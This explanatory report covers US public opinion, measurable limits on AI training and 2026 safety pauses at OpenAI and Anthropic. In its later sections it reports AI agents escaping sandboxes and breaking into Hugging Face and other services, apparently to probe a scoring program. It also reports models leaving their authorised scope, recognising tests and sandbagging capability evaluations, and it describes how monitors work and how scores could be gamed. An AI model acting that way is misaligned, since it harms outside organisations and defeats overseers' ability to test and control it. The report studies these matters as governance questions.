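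When asked how developers should proceed, 64% of respondents said they should never build superhuman AI or should build it only after confirming that people can control it and make it safe, including 30% who chose never. Another 16% favoured normal business processes or development as quickly as possible. In the announcement, Max Tegmark, the institute's president, claimed that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He apparently subtracted from 100 the 5% who supported fast, unregulated development, which would count people who were unsure, or content with normal business development, as opponents of a race.

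The survey also shows how much the level of support for a policy depends on the question asked. Of the respondents, 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove safety, so at least a third must have supported both. Someone can want a pause first and slow development afterwards, but the answers do not show which policy people would choose if they could have only one.

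Other pollsters have asked about that choice more directly. The AI Policy Institute, which researches and polls on advanced AI, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. Its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) reports that a majority favored measures to make the use of AI safe, rather than an outright ban or no regulation. In September, CBS News and YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Those results are closer to Amodei's pacing than to a permanent ban.

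The Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September 2026 whether AI in the United States was developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace. The margin of error was 2.9 points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% said too fast (76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans) and 8% said too slowly. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About half gave the same importance to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China.

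In an October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, 33% of respondents saw a high risk that the growth of AI would lead to human extinction, while 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. So most people who want slower development may be worried about jobs, hacking or dependence on machines, and evidence that extinction is unlikely might not change their view.

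These results are good evidence that most Americans want slower development and human control, but they do not settle whether a model should be trained. A person who answers "too fast" has not said how much risk they would accept in return for a new medicine. A disaster could also harm people outside the United States, and none of these pollsters interviewed them. The public does not have much confidence in elected politicians on AI either. Labow reports that 39% trust neither party to handle it well, a larger share than trusts either party.

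### Do voters and legislators know enough?

A developer could reasonably object that most voters and legislators do not understand the systems they would be limiting. In a Future of Life Institute poll, only 24% of respondents correctly answered 12 or more of 16 questions about what AI can do. Just under half knew how well AI can deceive people. A legislature that acts on mistaken beliefs could ban something harmless and overlook something dangerous.

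Some of that ignorance comes from the companies' own secrecy. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*, from May 2025, quotes the AI governance researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Dean Ball, who wrote that deliberative regulation is "simply impossible" if the public and even many experts have no idea what companies are building. In the article's examples from that spring, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published information about the safety tests, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without the usual safety document. Kokotajlo and Ball propose making developers disclose more, which would give voters better information and leave the decision to them.

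Better-informed voters also may not want to leave the decision to developers. In the Future of Life Institute survey, 79% of people who scored high on a test of AI knowledge thought possible human extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers. Low scorers were also the only group whose first choice to make decisions about advanced AI was technology companies. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the test counted knowing that AI can deceive people and resist shutdown as knowledge, and knowing this gives people more reason to worry. Expertise in the field may instead be linked to support for development, since 52% of respondents who worked in AI or machine learning supported developing it without restrictions.

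Nuclear and drug regulation provide a more practical answer to the objection, because in both fields experts estimate the risk and the law determines how much of it to tolerate. Since 1962, US law has required drug makers to show that a new drug is safe and, through well-controlled studies, that it works. Scientists at the Food and Drug Administration judge the studies. Members of Congress were able to require this evidence before a drug could be sold without understanding the drug's chemistry.

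In 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted numerical safety goals for nuclear plants. One is that an average person living near a plant should face a risk of prompt death from a reactor accident no greater than 0.1% of the risk that Americans generally face from all other accidents. Engineers can work out whether a reactor meets this goal by estimating how often parts such as pumps and valves fail, but their calculations could not have shown that the limit should be 0.1% rather than 1%. The commissioners chose that figure under powers that Congress gave them. A legislature can therefore set a general standard and leave an accountable body to make it precise.

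AI fits this arrangement only in part. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compares six existing ways of governing AI and points out that oversight depends on the overseer being able to evaluate what it oversees. The FDA had authorised more than 1,250 AI-based medical devices by early 2025, and it can evaluate most of them because they are narrow systems. Outside experts can review the evidence, and the agency can withdraw a device that proves unsafe. But frontier models can recognise a test and change their behaviour, and Rost argues that even full access to a model's weights and training records does not solve this. AI developers also have no equivalent of the failure rates for pumps and valves from which they could calculate the chance of a disaster.

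When the evidence is inconclusive, a legislature can still decide who bears the burden of proof. Drug law bars a manufacturer from selling a drug without enough evidence about it, but a US developer with too little evidence about its next model may train it anyway. Lawmakers could reverse that rule for AI without knowing how neural networks work, but they would need to know whether any developer could meet the new standard, because a standard that none could meet would amount to a ban.

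Rost also proposes two tests that bear on who has the right to decide. Those who make a decision should justify it publicly in terms that the people bound by it could reasonably accept, and those people should have a practical way to challenge or override it. Rost's ratings of the six cases are one analyst's judgements, but the tests come from mainstream political theory. A developer that trains a dangerous model on its own authority could pass the first test by publishing its reasons, but it would fail the second because people who own no shares and work for no AI company cannot overrule it. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who expects self-driving trucks to take his job, told the Los Angeles Times, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

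Developers have a good claim to decide whether to train a model when they risk only their own money. When they risk more than that, their expertise gives them a strong claim to be heard, but it does not entitle them to accept a danger on everyone else's behalf. A legislature has a better claim because voters can remove its members. People abroad cannot, however, and a US law would still expose them to whatever risk Congress allowed. To enforce any such decision, officials would need something they could measure before or during a training run.

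## What can a limit on AI development measure?

A limit on AI development needs a measurable quantity so that others can check whether a developer has obeyed it. Most proposals use training compute, which is the amount of arithmetic used to train a model; log-perplexity, which measures how well the model predicts text; or tests for dangerous capabilities. A developer can calculate training compute before training starts, but it indicates little about how dangerous the model will be. Capability tests provide much more information about the danger, but a developer can run them on the finished model only after training it.

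### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Engineers estimate the compute for pretraining with a short formula:

C ≈ 6ND

The formula C ≈ 6ND estimates training compute (C) from the number of active parameters (N) and the number of tokens in the training data (D). A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of a word. Parameters are the model's weights. Many models use only some of them for each token, and N counts only those. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per active parameter for each token. The computer performs about two to predict the token (a multiplication and an addition) and about four to work out how to adjust the parameters.

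A model with 10¹² (a trillion) active parameters and 2 × 10¹³ (20 trillion) tokens of training data therefore needs:

6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That is above the thresholds in both the European Union's AI Act (10²⁵ FLOP) and a US executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025 (10²⁶ FLOP).

An outsider can check a developer's reported compute against the hardware. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training keeps them busy at 40% of that speed. Together they perform 4 × 10¹⁹ useful operations a second, or about 1.2 × 10²⁶ in 35 days. An inspector who knows how many chips ran, and for how long, can therefore catch a developer who greatly understates the compute. Caputo (2025) adds in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that a high threshold places the burden of regulation on companies that can afford it.

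A fixed threshold weakens as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency improves threefold a year, then after three years a developer needs only a twenty-seventh of the compute to match the model above:

1.2 × 10²⁶ ÷ 3³ ≈ 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Suppose a model takes about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and the compute needed to match it falls threefold each year. A developer could match it while staying under a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP after only two months, and under the European threshold of 10²⁵ after about two years and three months. Threefold is a reasonable assumption, since Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed halves every eight months, or falls about 2.8-fold a year. If it halved every 14 months, the slow end of their range, the developer would still need 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP after three years, which is above the European threshold.

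The leading developers are unlikely to escape a threshold in this way, because they tend to put any savings into a more capable model. Developers a few years behind do escape it, with models that can now do what worried legislators when they wrote the rule. A legislature could lower the threshold by two-thirds every year to catch them, but the rule would then cover more and more companies.

Reinforcement learning complicates the count. The model has to write its attempts before it can learn from them, which takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, and learning from that token takes about six more. Suppose a developer pretrains a model with a trillion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens, using 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and then has it write and learn from two trillion tokens in RL:

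8 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹² = 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The total is 1.06 × 10²⁶ operations, so the developer crosses a threshold of 10²⁶ only if the rule counts both pretraining and RL. Even then, the rule gives an operation in RL the same weight as one in pretraining, although the two may add very different amounts of capability.

A limit on training compute doesn't count the compute used when people run a model. A reasoning model with a trillion active parameters uses about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to write a million tokens of reasoning, so it would have to do that 60 million times to use as much compute as the 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP training run. A user who pays for longer reasoning may get the model to solve problems it would fail if it answered at once, without changing its training compute. Caputo argues that the European threshold may miss the real source of capability in such models unless officials interpret the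 Act's phrase about "cumulative compute" used for training quite broadly.

Caputo wrote in January 2025 that pretraining may be reaching its limits. At the time, several companies had reportedly been disappointed by their latest pretraining runs, and some researchers thought good training text was running out. OpenAI's later figures suggest that the slowdown was temporary.

### Log-perplexity

Log-perplexity is a model's average error in predicting the next token of a text. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If it gave the tokens that really came next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₖ, then:

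log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₖ) ÷ k

Here ln is the natural logarithm and k is the number of tokens. If a model gave the three tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the logarithms add up to −2.30 and the score is 2.30/3, or 0.77. A lower score is better, and a model that gave every token a probability of 1 would score 0. Perplexity, without the "log", is e raised to this score. In the example it is about 2.2, roughly the uncertainty of a choice between two equally likely tokens.

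On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published scores for its models going back to GPT-3.5. It tested the models on a fixed snapshot of its code that it had kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The third column below shows each score as the average probability (a geometric mean) that the model gave to the correct token, assuming the scores use natural logarithms.

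| Model | Log-perplexity | Average probability of the correct token | Ability that OpenAI links to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Productive chain-of-thought reasoning |
| A later, unnamed model | about 0.76 | 47% | Solving open mathematics problems |
| Expected future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Unknown |

Pachocki argues that the measure has stayed useful while other tests have become obsolete. By the time of GPT-4, researchers had largely exhausted the benchmarks of the GPT-2 and GPT-3 era, and giving today's tests to those early models would make little sense. He expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be, and he says OpenAI may not be testing for them.

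He proposes that developers agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One milestone he suggests is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. Developers would then set further limits in the same way. His proposal does not specify where the first limit should lie or who would check compliance, and neither does the statement that Altman and Brockman published eight days later. His proposal also gives no date, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes. It does not specify how to measure the milestone, according to a Reuters report cited in International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric*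 (2026).

A limit on the score has a great advantage over a limit on compute, because better algorithms do not weaken it. If a developer learns to reach a score of 0.70 with a tenth of the compute, the model still scores 0.70. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* reproduces a comment in which an employee of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, makes this point in a personal capacity. Developers can also follow the score during a training run and stop before they reach a limit. They can forecast it fairly well beforehand, because prediction error falls in a regular way as compute and data increase.

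Forecasting the score is much easier than forecasting what a model with that score will be able to do. Pachocki concedes that perplexity does not directly correspond to any task people care about, and he identified the abilities in the table after the models had shown them. Mowshowitz doubts that the lower score necessarily caused the jump in mathematics, since nearly everything about the models was improving at once. Google DeepMind researchers also warn, according to PYMNTS, that a low score does not prove accuracy. A model gets credit for correctly predicting a common mistake in a text.

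A more serious weakness, which Pachocki also lists, is that the score leaves out progress after pretraining. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's graph as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. If developers had agreed in 2023 not to go much below GPT-4's score, OpenAI could have built GPT-5.2 without breaking the agreement. Caputo's warning about rules that assume pretraining drives progress fits those years well.

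It fits 2026 less well, because the scores began to improve quickly again with GPT-5.3. OpenAI attributes most of the improvement to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI progress, suspects that the shape of the graph is partly an artefact of OpenAI's way of measuring. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it has only a small amount of held-out data.

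The last difficulty Pachocki lists is that nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach. Part of any text is unpredictable, such as the name a programmer chooses for a variable. If that floor is 0.60 for OpenAI's code, going from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 38% of the error that a model could still avoid, but only 13% if the floor is 0.30. Pachocki expects smaller gains in the score to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the floor. If developers spaced their limits evenly, each step could therefore allow a bigger leap than the last.

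### The same prediction can get two scores

Companies divide text into tokens differently, which can make equally good models appear unequal. Suppose two models assign the same probability to an entire passage of 1,000 characters, so that each has a total loss of 200 nats (the unit of error when using natural logarithms). One company's software splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other's splits it into 400:

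- 200 ÷ 250 tokens = 0.8 per token
- 200 ÷ 400 tokens = 0.5 per token

The two models predicted the passage equally well, although the second looks far better. Dividing by the passage's 1,000 characters gives 0.2 for both.

Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, according to *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). A shared limit on the score per token would therefore make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit than they are. Three OpenAI employees quickly replied that the company had not made a specific proposal and that adjusting for the difference was easy. They are right that the adjustment is easy, but Davidmanheim's complaint is that a company acting in good faith would not leave its rivals to explain why a proposed common rule needs adjusting to be fair.

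Microsoft has shown that two companies can compare scores. With OpenAI's permission, it ran its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test text and reported a score of 0.819, close to that of the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Both companies split text the same way, so their scores are directly comparable. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, said that other companies might have to report bits per byte, which divides the total error by the text's size in bytes, much like counting per character. He added that they would need different test texts, since Microsoft's access to OpenAI's was a special case.

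Choosing those texts is harder than changing the units. A model trained on a lot of code will do well on code and perhaps less well on novels, and Pachocki notes that code was a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what they had trained on. The text also has to stay secret, because if it gets into the training data, a model can partly memorise it and score better without being more capable. But because OpenAI's test text is private code, outsiders cannot verify its figures, as Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out. An independent body could solve both the secrecy and verification problems by keeping its own secret texts and running every company's models on them.

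That body would also have to watch for cheating, because a developer facing a limit wants its model to look worse than it is. Zach Stein-Perlman, in a reply to Davidmanheim, argues that a developer could easily raise a model's perplexity while hardly harming the abilities it cares about. For example, it could move 10% of the probability in the model's predictions onto thousands of nonsense tokens. The likely tokens would stay in the same order, but log-perplexity would rise by about 0.105 (−ln 0.9), so a model at 0.65 would appear to be at about 0.755. The developer could undo the change after the test. An inspector with full access to the model would probably notice such a crude change. Davidmanheim thinks log-perplexity is harder to manipulate than most alternatives, though he agrees that deliberately worsening a model's score on a given text would be trivial.

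Most companies have not published a score. Mowshowitz wants Anthropic and Google to do so, and argues that even if scores can't be compared across companies, they would show how fast each company's models are improving. He grants that Anthropic may have a legal reason to wait, because US securities law makes new disclosures risky during the quiet period after its stock market flotation, which lasts until 14 December. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic has said that it prefers capability tests but has not named a specific alternative measure. Diario TI reports that Amodei welcomed OpenAI's metric as a step towards a common one.

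### Dangerous-capability tests

In a dangerous-capability test, testers give a model tasks such as breaking into a computer network and record how many it completes. A company can then set a capability threshold, a level of ability beyond which the company must show that specified safeguards are in place or stop. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two such thresholds. A model has "High" capability if it could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model has "Critical" capability if it could create unprecedented ways of causing severe harm, and OpenAI must then have safeguards during development as well.

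The framework applies these levels to biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A risk must be measurable, among other conditions, to be tracked this way. OpenAI's separate list of subjects it is still researching includes sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. Requiring measurability is sensible because a threshold that nobody can test is hard to enforce, but it excludes some of the risks that developers understand least.

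Capability tests measure the abilities that worry legislators, such as hacking. The result does not depend on whether a model learned to hack in pretraining or in RL, or on whether it needs an hour of reasoning to do it, as long as testers give it the tools and time an attacker would. Testers are therefore less likely to overlook a small but dangerous model than someone who looks only at compute or log-perplexity.

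Test results are less exact than a threshold makes them seem. Suppose a company has to stop if its model can complete half of all tasks of a certain kind, and the model completes 45 out of a sample of 100. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 55%, so the model may already be over the threshold. Testers would need about 2,400 such tasks to reduce the margin of error to two percentage points, and experts take a long time to write good ones. Results also depend on how many attempts testers allow, and an attacker who can tell when an attempt has worked needs only one success. A model that succeeds in only 5% of attempts will usually fail if testers let it try only once, but it has a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts.

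Testers can miss an ability if they do not know how to bring it out. Pachocki says that GPT-4 could already use chain-of-thought reasoning productively, and that this led OpenAI to develop the ability with targeted training and eventually to build its reasoning models. Someone who tested GPT-4 at its release by asking for immediate answers would have underestimated what developers could get from the same base model. Users may also find better prompts or build better tools after a model has passed its tests. A developer can allow for this by leaving a safety margin below the threshold, but can only guess how wide it should be.

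A model that can recognise tests makes alignment audits less reliable, and it could also fail a capability test on purpose, for example if it has learned that developers restrict models that do well. If a model breaks into a realistic test network, that is strong evidence that it can hack, provided that the test has no shortcut. Failure is weaker evidence, because the model may be unable to hack, lack the right tools, or be hiding its ability. Capability tests are therefore better at showing that a model is dangerous than that it is safe, although a developer that wants permission to continue needs to show that the model is safe.

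The tests also go out of date quickly. Karnofsky (2025), in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, argues that lasting benchmarks have become difficult to create. AI systems have matched people much sooner than expected, even on science questions that take human experts hours to answer with Google. This matters less for a threshold than for a ranking, because a model that passes a test of weapons knowledge is still dangerous when every other model passes it too. But testers need a harder test for the next threshold, and they must write it before they know what the next model can do.

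Developers can get an earlier warning by saving copies of a model as it trains and testing each one, so that they can stop if a dangerous ability starts to appear. However, a copy saved during pretraining has not yet been through reinforcement learning (RL), and testing it may reveal little about what the model will do after RL.

### Combining the measures

A limit can use compute to decide which training runs need attention, log-perplexity to warn developers as a run approaches unfamiliar territory, and capability tests to decide what safeguards the model needs. OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ", but it plans to pair the score with other tests, which partly follows this approach. If the measures disagree, a cautious rule would follow the most worrying result. That would stop some harmless models, but it would make the rule harder to evade by exploiting one measure's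 weakness.

Stein-Perlman has a deeper objection to limits on how capable a model may be. Researchers keep finding better algorithms while such a limit holds, so a company could make a sudden leap once it was free to train again, and so could a foreign rival that stole its methods. He would rather cap computing power. His second choice is to require a delay before companies use new models. A cap would slow research as well as training, but it would have to tighten as algorithms improved.

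| | Training compute | Log-perplexity | Dangerous-capability tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | The arithmetic that goes into training | How well a model predicts a chosen text | Whether a model can complete harmful tasks |
| When people know it | Before training, as an estimate; during and after, as a count | Before training, as a forecast; during and after, as a score | During training, for saved copies; after training, for the finished model |
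| Who can check it | An inspector with records of chips, running time and electricity | The developer now; outsiders if they have a shared or secret text and access to the model's probabilities | The developer, or outside experts with enough access, tools and time |
| How it goes out of date | Better algorithms reach the same ability with less compute, and more progress comes from compute spent at the time of use | Progress after pretraining does not show in the score, the test text leaks, or models approach an unknown floor | Models master the tests, users find new ways to bring out abilities, or models recognise that they are being tested |

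## What have AI companies held back on their own, and have they kept their promises?

A capability test restrains a developer only if the developer has decided beforehand what it will do with the result. The leading AI companies record such decisions in their safety frameworks. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew the strongest promise in its framework. Later that year, Anthropic and OpenAI each stopped or delayed some work, though no law required them to. Outsiders have confirmed some of the incidents that led to these pauses, but very little about the pauses themselves.

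### How a safety framework works

Under a safety framework, a company tests each new model against the framework's capability thresholds. If the model reaches a threshold, or the company can't rule out that it has, the company must add the matching safeguards. Executives then review the evidence and decide whether to continue training the model, use it internally or release it.

Anthropic went through these steps with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. One threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy concerned models that could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. After testing Opus 4, Anthropic could neither confirm nor rule out that it could do this. The company therefore strengthened its protection of the model's weights, added filters for weapons-related requests, and released the model.

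On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined under its Preparedness Framework that a model called Astra might have Critical capability in cybersecurity, so the model needed safeguards even during development. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then began to monitor all use of Astra with tools and required its strictest security for any work involving the model. Many training and testing jobs had to wait until staff had moved them to more secure systems. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, according to its post *Path to Astra*, and two days later it began to release GPT-6 Astra in a version that refuses advanced hacking requests. Even Critical, the framework's highest threshold, therefore allows development to continue, but with added safeguards and delays.

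The company sets the thresholds, runs most of the tests and judges its own safeguards. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has also allowed it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI announces the change and judges that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

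Anthropic promised in the first version of its policy, published in September 2023, to pause training if its models were becoming dangerous faster than it could add the required safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, February 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies more on disclosure, through a published roadmap of safety goals and regular Risk Reports on the company's models.

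Anthropic argued that a pause by one careful company could make the world less safe, because the least careful developers would then set the pace of development and the careful company would be unable to do research on the most advanced models. It also thought some of the safeguards it had promised for future models were beyond what one company could achieve alone.

Chris Painter of METR told TIME magazine that without clear cut-offs the danger could rise gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. Another objection is that a pledge to pause matters most when rivals are close behind, because the company is then most tempted to continue, and version 3.0 removed the pledge in that situation. Anthropic's argument about reckless rivals is serious, but it was just as true in 2023, when the company made the pledge.

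Under its new policy, if Anthropic releases a model "significantly more capable" than those in its last Risk Report, it must publish a discussion of how the model changes the report's analysis. The forum post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that Anthropic was late with the discussion for Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced on 7 April 2026. The post cites Anthropic's own documents as evidence that a few outside partners had the model well before that date. Whether Anthropic broke its rule depends on whether giving a model to a few partners counts as releasing it, and Anthropic interprets the rule itself.

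Outside reviewers have had some influence on the reports. METR (2026) reviewed the part of the February Risk Report on automated AI research, then updated its review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make in the public version.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software vulnerabilities, AI agents escaped their closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that they also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name. METR investigated the attack and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents took part. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

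OpenAI runs such agents in sandboxes, which were not completely sealed because the company had given them access to Artifactory, a third-party tool, so that models could install software packages. OpenAI had also seen earlier warning signs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own investigation found evidence that training may have inadvertently reinforced some of the behaviour behind the attack.

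After the attack, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed the remaining jobs one by one. For two weeks, it also paused RL training on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned RL run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*, but smaller training runs continued.

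OpenAI had previously monitored only the work it considered most dangerous. It now monitors all RL training and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If staff cannot dismiss the most serious kind of alert within 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to stop the activity. The company estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, so the new rules are a continuing burden, unlike a two-week pause.

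OpenAI also promised to revise its Preparedness Framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company insisted that the changes were part of a broader tightening of standards and not simply a response to the attack. The Astra result partly supports that account, but the first and most drastic measures came immediately after the attack.

### The September pause and what followed

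The escape that led to OpenAI's September pause happened on the 20th, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The pause also covered internal use of the most capable models with tools. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's statement that RL training and internal use of its frontier models resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. OpenAI announced this on 23 October, so for three weeks the public could not tell that training had restarted.

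During the pause, OpenAI used teams of AI agents to test its own defences. The agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, and OpenAI repaired the weaknesses they had used. One was a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that after OpenAI disclosed the flaw, Brotli's developers released updated versions and a public record of it. That record is independent evidence that OpenAI tested its defences, but it doesn't show which training runs OpenAI paused.

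The same report gives reasons for caution. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, had found several further vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified the repairs. OpenAI has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

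On 28 September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because in internal tests it did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do.

### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic had similar accidents. In July it disclosed that Claude models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security tests, and in September it disclosed a fourth incident. In all four, the models reached the open internet during tests that were supposed to be closed, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Anthropic's August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* said the company had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks.

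The delay Amodei announced on 30 November was different, because he said that no incident or credible suspicion of one had caused it. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes the main passage. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining from November to January because it had decided that its next generation of models required better security and alignment than the company had at the time. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. By his account, a company with a three-month lead would give up almost half of it. Lotz adds that Anthropic would postpone pretraining further if necessary.

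Anthropic's 14-day waiting period has a narrower effect, because it exempts work on alignment, security and safety. Researchers can also keep using the previous model, so the time they lose depends on how much better the new one is. They lose a little over a day if the new model would let them work 10% faster, and a week if it would let them work twice as fast. The rule therefore slows Anthropic most when a new model is much better at research, which is also when extra time for testing is most valuable.

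| Restraint in 2026 | Trigger | Activity stopped | Length | Cost claimed | Outside confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July and August | Attack on Hugging Face; signs of Critical hacking ability in Astra | RL training of its latest models for release; its largest planned RL run | Two weeks; until 28 August for the largest run | "Great cost and delays to frontier research" | Hugging Face and METR for the attack; none known for the pause |
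| OpenAI, September | A model gained internet access during training | Training, testing and internal use with tools of its most capable models | 11 days | "A real competitive cost" | A public record of one software flaw; none known for the pause |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests | Public release planned for October | No end date announced | None known | A press report, but no known outside test |
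| Anthropic, summer | Models reached the internet during closed tests | External cyber evaluations; higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks for the RL environments | None known | None known for the pause |
| Anthropic, next model | A higher standard for security and alignment, without an incident | Start of pretraining | At least six weeks, from November to January | "Very substantial" in a close race | None known, though Anthropic also disclosed a delay to investors |
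| Anthropic, waiting period | Completion of any model that advances the frontier | Use of that model to make later models more capable | 14 days for each model | None known | No outside check announced |

Both companies continued to release models throughout this period. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's pause, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. These releases are compatible with the pauses, because stopping training mostly delays models that would have been sold months later. Since new models kept coming out, customers and investors have seen few of the pauses' drawbacks so far.

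### A delay that nobody outside can see

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a newsletter article, makes the best case against taking Anthropic's delay on trust. Nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin, and Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough. The 14-day rule has the same weakness. Amodei has not said that anyone will check which jobs used the new model, and Anthropic decides what counts as capability research and what counts as safety research. For example, an experiment that tests whether a model follows instructions better could count as either.

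A commenter called Archimedes, replying to StanislavKrym's post, suggests how Anthropic could really delay while giving up almost nothing. It might have just finished pretraining one set of models and already planned to spend the next weeks on post-training, which would keep its computers as busy as before. Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, replies that the delay is only one of several sacrifices in Amodei's essay, which also describes moving a significant number of researchers from capability work to alignment and safety.

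Anthropic told investors about a delay before Amodei told the public. According to Tech Trenches, the company's prospectus, filed on 26 October, disclosed that it had "recently" put off pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month to better protect the weights against theft. The prospectus also warned that safety measures could slow Anthropic's progress relative to competitors. A false statement in a prospectus can lead to legal penalties, and even Tech Trenches concludes that Anthropic probably delayed something. The disclosure is the best available evidence for the delay, but it doesn't establish what Anthropic would have done in November without the delay.

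The article also objects that Anthropic's warnings keep coinciding with product launches and fundraising. This timing is weaker evidence of bad faith than it appears, because Anthropic released new models on three dates between September and November and went public in the same period. Almost any statement it made that autumn would have fallen close to one of those events.

The companies argue that restraint has lost them money and competitive position. Amodei writes that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Tech Trenches quotes his October claim that holding Mythos back from February to June probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The claim is plausible, since a company that withholds a finished product loses sales, but Anthropic hasn't published figures that would let anyone estimate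 the loss.

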